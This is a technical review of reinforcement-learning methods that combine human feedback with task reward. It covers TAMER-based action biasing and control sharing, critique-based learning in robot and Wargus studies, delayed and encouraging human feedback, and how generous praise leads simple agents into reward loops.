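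Control sharing is more abrupt. The probability p starts at 1, so the agent does what the TAMER agent would do throughout the first episode. With the same 2% reduction, it follows the TAMER agent about half the time after 34 episodes. The agent's Q-values don't affect how often this happens. If the second action had a Q-value of −60 instead of −98, the agent would keep its own choice under action biasing at a weight of 10, since −64 is higher than −94, but control sharing would overrule it as often as before.

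### Results in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone used two saved models from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car, the best performer and one near the middle of the group. For each combination of method, model and starting Q-value, they did at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. The Q-values started either at 0, which is optimistic because every real value is negative, or at about −120, which is pessimistic.

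They measured total reward over all 500 episodes and performance over the last 100. The baseline was Sarsa(λ) without a teacher, using the optimistic start because it suited Sarsa(λ) better. The table gives the results for the pessimistic start, which suited nearly all the combinations better.

| Method | Result compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
| --- | --- |
| Action biasing | Highest total reward of all methods with both models |
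| Control sharing | Second-highest total reward, and level with action biasing over the last 100 episodes |
| Added reward | Better on both measures |
| Q augmentation | Better on both measures |
| Initial Q-values | Not consistently better in total reward |
| Potential-based reward | Least influence of all methods |
| Extra action | Much better total reward with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
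| Extra feature | Worse total reward with both models |

The teacher's help improved final performance as well as early learning. When Knox and Stone let Sarsa(λ) run alone for 1,000 episodes, almost all the combinations that had beaten its final performance after 500 episodes were still ahead. A plausible reason is that the teacher led the agent to a better kind of policy than it would have found by itself. Action biasing and control sharing also earned more total reward than a TAMER agent that only followed the best teacher's model.

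The design favours the combinations in two ways. The 500 episodes don't include the session in which the teacher trained the model, and for every method with a constant or weight to set, Knox and Stone tried four to six values and reported the best. But they kept the learning settings they had tuned for Sarsa(λ) alone, which probably held the combinations back.

### Why some methods failed

The TAMER model's influence fades smoothly in three of the four successful methods, but in none of the four unsuccessful ones. Three of the unsuccessful methods also change the learner's Q-function at the outset, by giving it different starting values, an extra feature or an extra action. Knox and Stone suggest that the tuned settings no longer suited the altered learner. The extra feature was the model's prediction, which has a value for every state and action. Because the agent estimated Q-values as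 a weighted sum of features, each change to this feature's weight also shifted the estimates everywhere at once.

The corridor robot shows why potential-based reward failed. Suppose a consistent teacher gives +1 for every step right and −1 for every step left. The highest predicted reward is then +1 in every square, so every square has the same score and moving between them adds a reward of 0 in either direction. The conversion therefore discards everything the teacher conveyed about which way to go. Knox and Stone likewise conclude that human reward seems to carry information about which action is better in a state, but little about which states are better. They add that the teachers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about how good states are.

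The weakness is the source of the potential, since a potential that does rank states can help on this task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the car's speed as the potential in Mountain Car. With a suitable constant added to the potential, deep learning agents reliably learned better policies than the other agents compared, including those without shaping.

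### Why optimistic starting values spoil the help

Optimistic starting values normally help an agent explore. Every action it tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to one it hasn't tried. This works against a teacher who steers the agent towards good actions.

Suppose the teacher's preferred action leads to the top of the hill in 100 steps, so its correct value is −100. If Q-values start at an optimistic 0, the value of this action falls towards −100 as the agent learns. An action the agent has avoided on the teacher's advice stays at 0 and looks better, and the agent can discover that it isn't only by trying it.

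With a pessimistic start, the favourite rises from −120 to −100 while the alternative stays at −120, so experience confirms the advice. If the advice is bad and leads to the goal in 150 steps, the favourite falls to −150 and the agent turns to the alternative. This works only if the starting value lies between the results of good and bad policies. Knox and Stone chose −120 because they had seen that a good policy could reach the goal from anywhere in about 120 steps or fewer. On a new task, the designer needs some idea of a good result before training begins.

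### A second task, and the choice of weight

Results from one task, using the best of several weights, are a narrow basis for a recommendation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) therefore retested the four successful methods on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. One of the two researchers trained the cart pole model.

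On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER agent, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. On cart pole, Q augmentation also beat both on both measures, but it did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing. Added reward made no significant difference there, even at its best weight.

The methods ranked in the same order for sensitivity to the weight. Knox and Stone compared how badly each method did at its worst setting, how wide a range of settings helped, and whether any single setting worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing were the least sensitive, followed by Q augmentation and then added reward. Low sensitivity matters when repeating the training at several weights is impractical, as on a real robot.

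Methods did better the more directly they affected which action the agent chose, and worse if they interfered more with how it updated its Q-values. Q augmentation does both, and its performance fell in between. Knox and Stone point out that these results go against common practice, since researchers who combine human reward with a task reward most often propose adding the two. The added reward is usually meant to guide exploration, which action biasing does directly while still letting the agent learn accurate values.

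Knox and Stone cite a 2011 study by Sridharan in which action biasing also improved learning in a simulated football exercise where three players keep the ball from two opponents. Sridharan set the weight automatically, raising it when the model and the agent's own Q-values agreed more often on which action to take.

### Teaching while the agent learns

In all these tests the teacher finished before the agent began to learn from the task reward. That order makes sense when teaching takes fewer resources than learning from the task reward, for example when a person can train the model in a simulator before the real robot starts. But a teacher may also want to step in when an agent that is already learning gets stuck.

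A weight that fades on a fixed schedule doesn't allow this, because it may be close to zero when the teacher arrives. Raising the weight everywhere wouldn't work either, because the model may be unreliable in situations the teacher hasn't seen. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, solved this by giving the model more influence in situations like those where the teacher had recently given feedback. To track those situations, they adapted eligibility traces, which normally record recent actions.

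The program describes the car's position and speed by a grid of overlapping patches. Each patch has an activity between 0 and 1, which shows how close the current situation is to its centre, and a trace between 0 and 1, which shows how recently the teacher was active there. The weight in any situation is

w = c × (sum of trace × activity) / (sum of activity)

where c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose c is 100 and three patches are active at 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If the teacher has just been working in this area and the traces are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the weight is 100 × 1.7 / 2 = 85. In a part of the track where the traces are 0.1, 0 and 0, it is only 5. With Q-values of −100 and −80 and the same predictions as before, 0.6 and −0.4, a weight of 85 makes the agent take the teacher's favourite, and a weight of 5 leaves it with its own.

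In this first version, a single signal from the teacher raised the traces at once. Without feedback they shrank by 0.02% per step, which cut the teacher's influence to about a tenth over 100 episodes. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) made the rise more gradual. While the teacher is training the agent, each step adds a fifth of a patch's activity to its trace, so the trace of a fully active patch takes five steps to reach 1. The agent therefore keeps following its own policy for a while, and the teacher can praise what it already does well instead of teaching everything again.

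This design is a compromise between responding quickly to feedback, so that the teacher can see its effect, and keeping what the agent has learned from the task reward. The teacher also needs steady behaviour to judge. Control sharing makes this difficult because the agent can switch between two policies from one step to the next, so the teacher can't easily tell which action to praise.

### Added reward collapses after the teacher leaves

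Knox, Setapen and Stone compared action biasing with added reward in 120 live sessions, with two of them acting as teachers. In each session, teaching began at the start, after 20 episodes or after 60, and lasted ten episodes. The agent then learned alone until episode 500.

Action biasing earned significantly more reward than Sarsa(λ) alone at all three starting times, although the advantage for the latest start is less certain after correcting for differences in starting positions. Added reward did worse than having no teacher, though not always significantly. It also improved the agent's performance at first, but within 50 episodes of the teacher leaving, performance fell sharply and took about 100 episodes to recover.

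Knox and colleagues attribute the damage to the way the agent adds up future reward. An agent that learns from R + wĤ treats predicted praise like any other reward, and in Mountain Car it doesn't discount future reward. The Q-value of an action therefore gradually comes to include all the praise the agent expects to collect later. This takes time, which would explain why the damage appeared only after the teacher had gone. Action biasing amounts to giving human reward a discount factor of 0, so each prediction counts once, for the action it is about.

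The size of the added reward probably made things worse. The largest weight was 10, so a predicted human reward of 1 turned the −1 for a step into +9. Fifty episodes later the weight would have fallen to about 3, and the same step would still have earned about +2. An agent could then earn more reward by taking longer to reach the goal.

Action biasing also avoids the loop between squares A and B. Unlike the bonus in PIES, its bonus doesn't include future praise, so it gives the agent no reason to turn back at B. An agent with correct Q-values therefore goes on to the goal.

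Some of the models from the live sessions were so flawed that a TAMER agent following them would have driven back and forth forever from certain starting positions. With action biasing, these models helped as much as the sound ones. When teaching began at the start, for example, the average reward per episode was −99 with the flawed models and −98 with the others. The task reward penalises every extra step, so the agent learned to escape the loops.

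### Is it worth teaching an agent that has already started?

In their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone tested live teaching with action biasing and control sharing on Mountain Car and cart pole. One of the two researchers taught the agent, starting either from the first episode or after it had learned from the task reward alone for 20 to 25 episodes. Each session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole.

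Every combination did better than Sarsa(λ) alone. The smallest improvement came from control sharing on cart pole with a late start, which still earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). Each method had only three runs per task and starting time, too few to show statistical significance, and the teacher knew the algorithm well.

Agents taught from the beginning earned more reward over the whole run. Knox and Stone also examined whether someone who starts teaching late should build on what the agent has learned or reset it. They compared the two groups over equal numbers of episodes, counted from the start of teaching. The agents with earlier experience did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, even though they had received fewer episodes of teaching, so a late teacher should keep what the agent has learned.

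### DQN-TAMER

*DQN-TAMER* extended the approach to neural networks in 2018. One network learns Q-values from the task reward with DQN (deep Q-network), the standard neural version of Q-learning, and a second learns to predict human reward, as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two networks' outputs. Both weights start at 1, and the weight on human reward shrinks by 0.01% at every step, halving after about 6,900 steps. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the method as essentially Deep TAMER plus action biasing.

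Arakawa and colleagues developed DQN-TAMER and tested it in a small maze and in a game where a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. A program gave the feedback in place of a human teacher, sending +1 when a move shortened the distance to the target and −1 otherwise. When this feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task reward and outperformed DQN, Deep TAMER and a DQN agent with the feedback added to its reward.

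Arakawa and colleagues made the program imitate some human limits. Depending on the test, its signals could arrive up to two steps late, go missing or stop partway through. The program also ignored walls when measuring distance, so it would penalise the right move wherever the route led around a wall. An agent that relied on this feedback alone could get stuck at such points, whereas gradually reducing the feedback's weight lets the task reward take over. The 2021 survey notes that real feedback also tends to be too positive, depends on the agent's current policy and changes over time, so these results may not carry over to human teachers. It also describes the improvement over the other methods as slight. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car with a real person, using software to read approval and disapproval from facial expressions. The car learned to get through a maze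 although the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but the demonstration had no comparison group.

### Added reward and machine advisers in recent work

Zhang and colleagues and Ji and Chen, with recordings from 50 teachers, ran much larger tests of a learned human-reward model alongside a task reward. Both used added reward, the weaker method in Knox and Stone's tests, without fading it out. It still worked well in the mazes, perhaps because the ratings were too small for the agent to profit from delay, which it could do in Mountain Car. Neither experiment included action biasing, so they show that added reward can work but not that it is better. Adding reward is also easier when actions are continuous, because action biasing has to search infinitely many actions for the one with the highest sum of two predictions.

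Other recent systems replace the teacher with a large AI model but still make its influence temporary. In *MIRA* (2026), advice from a language model adjusts the agent's estimate of how much better an action is than the average action in the same state. The advice can make the most difference early in training, when these estimates are nearly the same for every action. Its weight shrinks as the estimates improve, which gives the agent a chance to unlearn bad advice.

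*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) is closer to control sharing. A model that interprets images suggests actions, and the agent trains partly by imitating them until a fixed step, when this influence stops abruptly. Imitation is also skipped whenever the agent's own value estimates already favour the suggested action, because otherwise the agent would become too certain of that action too early and stop exploring. The same check would make sense with a human teacher, whose praise is least useful for actions the agent already prefers.

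## Critiquing a policy between rounds of practice

Unlike a TAMER teacher, a teacher who critiques a finished run doesn't have to react while the agent is acting. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) used an early form of critique to teach a simulated robot to intercept a ball. The teacher first demonstrates the task. The robot then tries it alone, the teacher flags the stretches where it did badly, and the robot updates its policy.

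Argall and colleagues measured how often the robot succeeded and how efficiently, but it received no task reward and learned only from the demonstrations and the flags.

### Relying less on a bad example

The robot stores the demonstrations as a list of examples, each pairing a situation with the action the teacher took. In a new situation, it finds the example with the most similar situation and copies the teacher's action, which makes this a *nearest-neighbour* policy. When the teacher flags part of a practice run, the program makes the robot rely less on the examples it was copying at the time.

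One simple way to write this update gives each example i a penalty, m_i, which starts at 1. The robot copies the example with the smallest m_i × d(s, s_i), where d(s, s_i) is the distance between the current situation and the stored one. Each flagged moment raises the penalty of the example behind it:

m_i ← m_i + κ / d(s, s_i)

The constant κ sets how much a flag raises an example's penalty. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the robot is at a distance of 0.5 from example A and 0.58 from example B. It copies A, turns too late and misses the ball, and the teacher flags the turn. A's penalty rises to 1 + 0.1 / 0.5 = 1.2, which increases its scaled distance to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The next time the robot is in this situation, it copies B.

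The robot keeps A as an example. In a situation 0.1 from A and 0.5 from B, the distances count as 0.12 and 0.5, so it still copies A. This makes sense because A may be right for the situation the teacher recorded and wrong only further away. Dividing the penalty by the distance has a similar purpose. If the robot fails while copying a distant example, the likely cause is a gap in the demonstrations, so the example gets a small penalty. If it fails very close to the example, the example itself is probably bad, so the penalty is larger.

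Argall and colleagues argue that people are better at judging a performance than at judging what an algorithm needs, so their teacher only has to flag what looked wrong, and the program traces the cause.

### Better than the teacher's own demonstrations

Critiques improved both the robot's success rate and its efficiency. In *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (2009), the same researchers call the method Binary Critiquing and report that the robot outperformed its teacher on both measures. A robot that only copies can surpass its teacher by no longer using the weaker parts of the demonstrations and keeping the stronger ones.

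Flagging the poor stretches of a robot's run can't add an action that is missing from the demonstrations. If the teacher turned too late in every demonstration, flagging late turns only makes the robot switch from one late turn to another. Argall, Browning and Veloso dealt with this in 2008 by letting the teacher correct a poor stretch as well as flag it. In *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, the program translates general advice into numerical changes to the robot's actions and stores the corrected run as new examples. On a Segway robot that had to drive to a given position, this worked as well as or better than giving more demonstrations.

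Argall's thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* (2009), points out that a teacher can comment on a recorded run without getting the robot back into the situation being corrected. To demonstrate the right action instead, the teacher would have to recreate that situation, which can be difficult or impossible with a moving robot.

### Marking moves in a recorded battle

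Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) note in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* that this earlier work had no period of independent practice and no tests with ordinary users, and they added both. Their agent controlled five soldiers fighting five enemies in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. At each decision point, the agent chose which of the ten units on the map each soldier should attack, including those on its own side. The task reward was positive for inflicting damage and negative for taking it, with a bonus for each kill and a penalty for each loss.

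Learning alternates between two stages:

1. In the critique stage, the teacher watches a battle fought with the current policy. They can pause it, scroll back and forth, and mark any action available to any soldier as good or bad.
2. In the practice stage, the agent fights ten battles alone. It then looks for a better policy using every battle and every mark collected so far.

The game moves too fast for other kinds of teaching. Judah and colleagues note that real-time signals like TAMER's would be hard to give because several soldiers act at once, and that the controls are too difficult for most people to demonstrate good play.

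Pausing also removes the problem of credit assignment between teacher and agent, because each mark applies to one soldier's action at one moment. And the teacher can mark actions the agent didn't take. If a soldier attacks a healthy enemy while a badly wounded one stands next to it, the teacher can mark that attack as bad and attacking the wounded enemy as good.

### One objective for battles and marks

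The agent's policy gives each action a probability. It scores an action by a weighted sum of 27 features, such as the target's health and the number of friendly soldiers already attacking it, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp( f(s, a) · θ )

Here f(s, a) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. All five soldiers use the same weights, so a mark on one soldier's action changes how the others behave in similar situations.

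Judah and colleagues did not add the teacher's feedback to the reward, because they found the meaning of such a sum unclear in general. They kept the two kinds of evidence in separate terms and chose the weights that maximise

J = λ U(θ, T) − (1 − λ) L(θ, C)

U estimates, from the recorded battles T, how much task reward the policy would earn. L measures how much the policy disagrees with the teacher's critiques, C. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. At λ = 1 the agent learns only from the task reward, and at λ = 0 it learns only from the critiques.

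The recorded battles come from older policies, so U has to adjust for the difference. It weights each battle by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the policy that actually fought it. Suppose the agent has recorded one battle worth +100 and another worth −50. If the new policy is twice as likely to produce the win and half as likely to produce the loss, the estimate is

(2 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50)) / (2 + 0.5) = 70

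The plain average is 25. The agent can calculate these weights without knowing how the game works, because the game responds to a given action the same way under either policy, so its part in the calculation cancels out. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy differs greatly from the old ones, because a few battles then dominate the sum.

### Several actions can be equally good

A soldier facing two equally wounded enemies can attack either. Judah and colleagues therefore assume that in each state the teacher has in mind a *set* of actions, O(s), that are equally good and better than the rest. The policy should put as much probability as possible on this set, and it doesn't matter how the probability is divided within it. In the soldier's case, a policy that gives the two attacks probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 is as good as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.

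Teachers rarely mark every good action. They might mark the agent's action as bad and one alternative as good, and leave the other good alternatives unmarked. If the program treated the marked good actions as the only good ones, it would try to teach the agent to prefer one good action over another for no reason, and that preference can be hard to learn.

The program instead estimates the chance that each action belongs to the set:

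| The teacher's mark | Chance that the action is in the set |
| --- | --- |
| Good | 1 − ε⁺ |
| Bad | ε⁻ |
| None | δ |

ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the rates at which the teacher wrongly marks actions as good or bad, and δ is the chance that an unmarked action is good.

### Deriving the loss

The policy's expected probability of choosing an action in the set is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the chance that the action belongs to the set, multiplied together. Let π(c⁺) be the total probability that the policy gives to actions marked good, and π(c⁻) the total for actions marked bad. Unmarked actions share what is left, so the expected probability is

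(1 − ε⁺) π(c⁺) + ε⁻ π(c⁻) + δ [1 − π(c⁺) − π(c⁻)]

Collecting terms and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss in Judah and colleagues' Theorem 1, where the sum runs over all the states in the critique data:

L = −Σ log [ δ + (1 − ε⁺ − δ) π(c⁺) + (ε⁻ − δ) π(c⁻) ]

With ten actions there are 1,024 possible sets, but the formula needs only two totals from the policy.

In their experiments, Judah and colleagues assumed that teachers make no mistakes (ε⁺ = ε⁻ = 0) and that an unmarked action is as likely to be good as not (δ = 0.5). The expression in brackets then becomes 0.5 × [1 + π(c⁺) − π(c⁻)], so

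L = −Σ log [ 1 + π(c⁺) − π(c⁻) ] + k

where k is a constant: log 2 for every state in the data. The paper prints this last formula without the minus sign. Anyone who implements the method should put it back, because minimising the printed version would push the agent towards the actions the teacher marked as bad.

Suppose that in some state the policy gives probability 0.3 to an action marked good, 0.4 to one marked bad and 0.3 to unmarked actions. The expected probability of a good choice is 0.5 × (1 + 0.3 − 0.4) = 0.45, and the loss, including the constant, is −log 0.45 = 0.80. If training raises the good action's probability to 0.6 and lowers the bad one's to 0.1, the expected probability of a good choice rises to 0.5 × (1 + 0.6 − 0.1) = 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29.

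A state without marks has a loss of 0.69 whatever the policy does there, so it has no influence. If the teacher marks only the bad action in the example, the loss starts at −log 0.3 = 1.20 and falls to 0.69 once the policy stops choosing that action. The loss is the same whichever other actions gain the probability, so the agent can find the best one through practice.

Assuming that teachers make no mistakes is risky. If the teacher wrongly marks an action as bad when the policy already chooses it 99% of the time, the loss is −log 0.005 = 5.3, far more than the marks in the example above contribute. Allowing for a 10% error rate on "bad" marks would reduce the loss to 2.3. Judah and colleagues list better models of real users as future work.

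### Choosing the weight by trying eleven values

The best λ depends on how good the teacher's marks are, which nobody knows in advance. The two terms also have different units, one based on the game's rewards and the other on logarithms of probabilities, so λ = 0.5 doesn't give them equal influence. Judah and colleagues found it hard to set a schedule for λ because the best value varied widely between users, tasks and sets of critiques.

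Their program therefore tries 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each value, it finds the policy that maximises J and runs that policy in several battles. It then keeps the policy with the highest average reward. This works because the agent stores all its data and can fit a new policy to it as often as needed. Judah and colleagues doubt that a method that learns step by step could do the same.

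The program compares the candidates by task reward alone, so a teacher can't easily lead the agent away from the task. If the marks are misleading, the policies that follow them should lose battles, and the program should choose a value of λ closer to 1. However, this protection depends on the comparison being reliable, and with few battles per candidate, a mediocre policy can win by luck.

At three battles per candidate, the comparison would also need 33 extra battles, while each practice stage adds only ten to the data. Extra battles are easy to run in a game, but the same number of trials would be hard to run on a physical robot.

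### Replaying four people's critiques

Judah and colleagues first tested the method with critiques saved from their study of live teaching. They used two maps that differed only in where the soldiers started. For each map, they picked the users whose agents had done best and worst with critiques plus practice, and gave a new agent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each user's marks. The agent then practised for up to 100 battles. The scores below, averaged over five runs, are the hit points the winning side had left, negative if the agent lost.

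| User | Map | Marks | All marks, no practice | Half the marks, 100 battles | All marks, 100 battles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 21.0 | −0.4 | 87.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 53.6 | 118.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 115 | −96.0 | −9.0 | 92.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 33 | 160.0 | 99.4 | 161.2 |

Pure reinforcement learning scored −79.2 on map 1 and −33.7 on map 2 after 100 battles, and only −7.4 and 12.1 after 500. The comparison is fair because Judah and colleagues had found this learner generally more effective on the task than Q-learning and another standard method. With all of a user's marks, three of the four agents beat the 500-battle results before any practice, and the fourth did so after practice.

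More critiques usually meant better results. No agent found a winning policy in 100 battles with only a quarter of the marks, but all four did with three quarters. More practice also helped, especially at first. The scores make this improvement look smoother than it was because each one is for the best policy found so far, so a bad round of practice hardly shows. Judah and colleagues say their conclusions are the same if they score the latest policy instead.

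The quality of the marks seems to matter more than their number. User 4 gave the fewest marks, 33, and produced the best agent, which needed almost no practice. User 3 gave 115, but the resulting agent lost badly until it had practised. Going from half to three quarters of User 3's marks lowered the agent's score before practice from −86 to −130, though after 20 battles the agent with more marks was ahead again. Judah and colleagues suggest that some of the added marks were wrong and that practice corrected for them.

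A small set of critiques can also be worse than none. With a quarter of User 2's marks, the agent scored −83.0 after 100 battles, well below the −33.7 of pure reinforcement learning on the same map. In principle, the program could have avoided this by choosing λ = 1. The low score may have arisen because the agent plays most of its practice battles with its current policy, so a few misleading marks that distort the policy also make the experience it collects less useful.

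### Ten people teaching live

In the live study, ten people who had never used the system, six of whom had a background in computer science, each taught two agents, one on each map. One agent learned from critiques alone, and the other from critiques plus practice. Sessions lasted 30 minutes without practice and 60 minutes with it. Each practice stage took three to seven minutes, and Judah and colleagues wanted people to have time to give both agents about the same amount of advice.

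| Level reached | Users with critiques alone | Users with critiques plus practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 (8 when the maps are added up) |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of agents did far better than pure reinforcement learning, even though it had much more time. But practice didn't give the agents the advantage it had in the simulations, and critiques alone did slightly better.

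The size of this lead is uncertain because the paper's figures for level 50 are inconsistent. Overall, it reports that six out of ten users reached that level with critiques plus practice, but its results by map, two out of four on map 1 and six out of six on map 2, add up to eight. The map 2 figure also matches the text, according to which everyone on that map reached level 50. If eight is correct, the difference at that level is one person. Either way, ten users are too few to show that practice does harm.

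Judah and colleagues give several likely reasons for the result, based on questionnaires and on watching the users. People disliked waiting for practice to finish. With critiques alone, they saw the effect of their marks almost at once, and most gave the critique-only agent nearly twice as much advice, even though its session was half as long.

Some agents also came back from practice with poor policies that seemed to ignore the teacher's latest critique. This frustrated the teachers and probably made their later critiques worse. The choice of λ may have contributed. If a policy with a high λ happened to do well in its test battles, the program would keep it even if it went against most of the teacher's marks, and the teacher had no way of knowing why.

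The simulations suggest that the difference in the amount of advice alone could explain the result. For three of the four users, an agent with all the marks and no practice did better than one with half the marks and 100 practice battles. If waiting halves the number of critiques, practice has to make up for a large loss before it brings any benefit.

Judah and colleagues also had to use shorter practice stages than a real application would, because users were waiting at the screen. They propose that teachers check in from time to time while the agent practises on its own, but they did not test this, so their study doesn't show how well the method works when teachers don't have to wait during practice.

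### Written critiques for language models

Developers now use written critiques to train language models, but the critic is often another model. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model attempt each reasoning problem several times. If every attempt failed, a critic commented on the answers step by step, the model revised them, and it then learned from both the attempts and the revisions. The critic was GPT-4o, another model, the learner itself or, in simpler versions, a rule that only reported whether the answer was correct. On eight benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.1% with GPT-4o's critiques, 44.6% when told only whether its answers were correct, and 42.7% with the better of two methods that used only numerical rewards. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026)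 also used a large model's critiques, to train a smaller model to give better first answers when no critic is available. The smaller model's accuracy on a logic puzzle was 37% after training on rewards alone and 80% or 88% with critiques, depending on the method.

Critiques written by people are expensive, so researchers tend to use them to train the judge rather than the model it judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide which of two replies is better, with an extra reward if its reasons match those in human critiques from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset with written feedback from more than 7,000 people. Without this check, a judge can pick the right reply for the wrong reasons, and in the paper's tests 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural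 Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to Judah and colleagues' alternation of practice and critique. Its language model trains against an automatic grader, and between rounds an expert writes fresh feedback on the model's latest work, which is used to update the grader. When the task was planning experiments for AI alignment research, this method matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores while using a tenth as many expert assessments. But the expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would need as few assessments from human critics.

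## Handling late, inconsistent and missing feedback

The teachers in the Wargus study could pause a recorded battle before marking a move, but most teachers have to react while the agent keeps moving. They also don't always use "good" and "bad" as the learning algorithm expects. They praise an agent to encourage it, reward what they want it to do next, make mistakes, raise their standards and often give no feedback. Each of these causes a different problem, and fixing one can make another worse.

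### Late signals

Delay is the easiest fault to correct, because people's reaction times fall within a fairly narrow range. TAMER divides each signal among recent actions, and Zhang and colleagues moved every rating back by a fixed time. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as a judgement of the agent's current behaviour, combines the two approaches. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a test of COACH on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The program applied each signal to the action six steps earlier, or about 0.2 seconds, and used an eligibility trace to share it with older actions. With λ = 0.95, an action 0.8 seconds before the signal got 40% as much credit as the one six steps back.

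If the task allows it, the agent can wait for feedback. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) made Pac-Man stand still for a moment after each move so that people had time to judge the move.

### Praise for an action that hasn't happened yet

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learned by Q-learning, and the teachers gave rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The click recorded what the teacher meant but did not affect learning.

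The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight teachers, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had used last. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl or tray there is not worth praising at any point in the recipe, so the reward must have meant "use this".

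Q-learning can't use a reward as guidance about the next action. Suppose Sophie has just turned towards the shelf and the teacher sends +1 to encourage her to pick up the bowl. The update raises the value of turning towards the shelf but teaches Sophie nothing about picking up the bowl, so she may still reach for the eggs next.

In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave people a separate way to guide the agent. A left click still sent a reward, while a right click on an object told Sophie what to attend to next. Najar and Chetouani explain that such guidance narrows the agent's choice to a few actions. With guidance, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article. The benefit did not depend on skilled teaching, as guidance helped both an expert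 following a strict protocol and ordinary players in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006).

People also guide better when they can see that the agent needs help. In another version, Sophie looked at an object before acting on it, and looked longer when it was less certain what to do. Teachers then gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few.

### Praise as encouragement

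On average, 69.8% of the rewards in the first kitchen study were positive. Most teachers gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so good performance does not explain the imbalance. Several said they thought the agent would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that, because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward, teachers may conclude that it is ignoring them and stop criticising.

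Thomaz and Breazeal tested a remedy for each explanation. When people could send a reward to Sophie itself, separately from rewards about the kitchen, the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out. This fits the idea that some of the earlier praise was encouragement. In the other test, Sophie undid its last action after a negative reward, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. MacQuarrie reports that teachers then felt less ignored and that the robot learned faster. Undoing an action also returns the agent to the state where it made the mistake, so it can try something else while the teacher is still watching.

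### Why mostly positive reward creates loops

An agent that adds up future reward can exploit a generous teacher. Praise on one stretch of a route caused the loop between squares A and B, but praising every correct move can also cause a loop if the agent gives enough weight to future reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in a grid of 8 by 5 cells. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the other end of the same row without entering the six cells in between, so the shortest safe route takes nine moves. A simulated teacher gave +1 for each correct move, +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 for anything else. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns +1 on every second move. Whether this is worth more than finishing depends on the discount factor:

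| Discount factor | Value of the nine-move route | Value of stepping forward and back forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 12.3 | 50.3 |

The Q-learning agent in this test used a discount factor of 0.99 and learned to avoid finishing, even though the teacher made no mistakes.

*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, reports similar loops in a small version of Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road. When each "right" added a reward of more than 1, the frog could circle endlessly, so the researchers had to keep the reward at 1. In their version of Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came close and forced it to leave.

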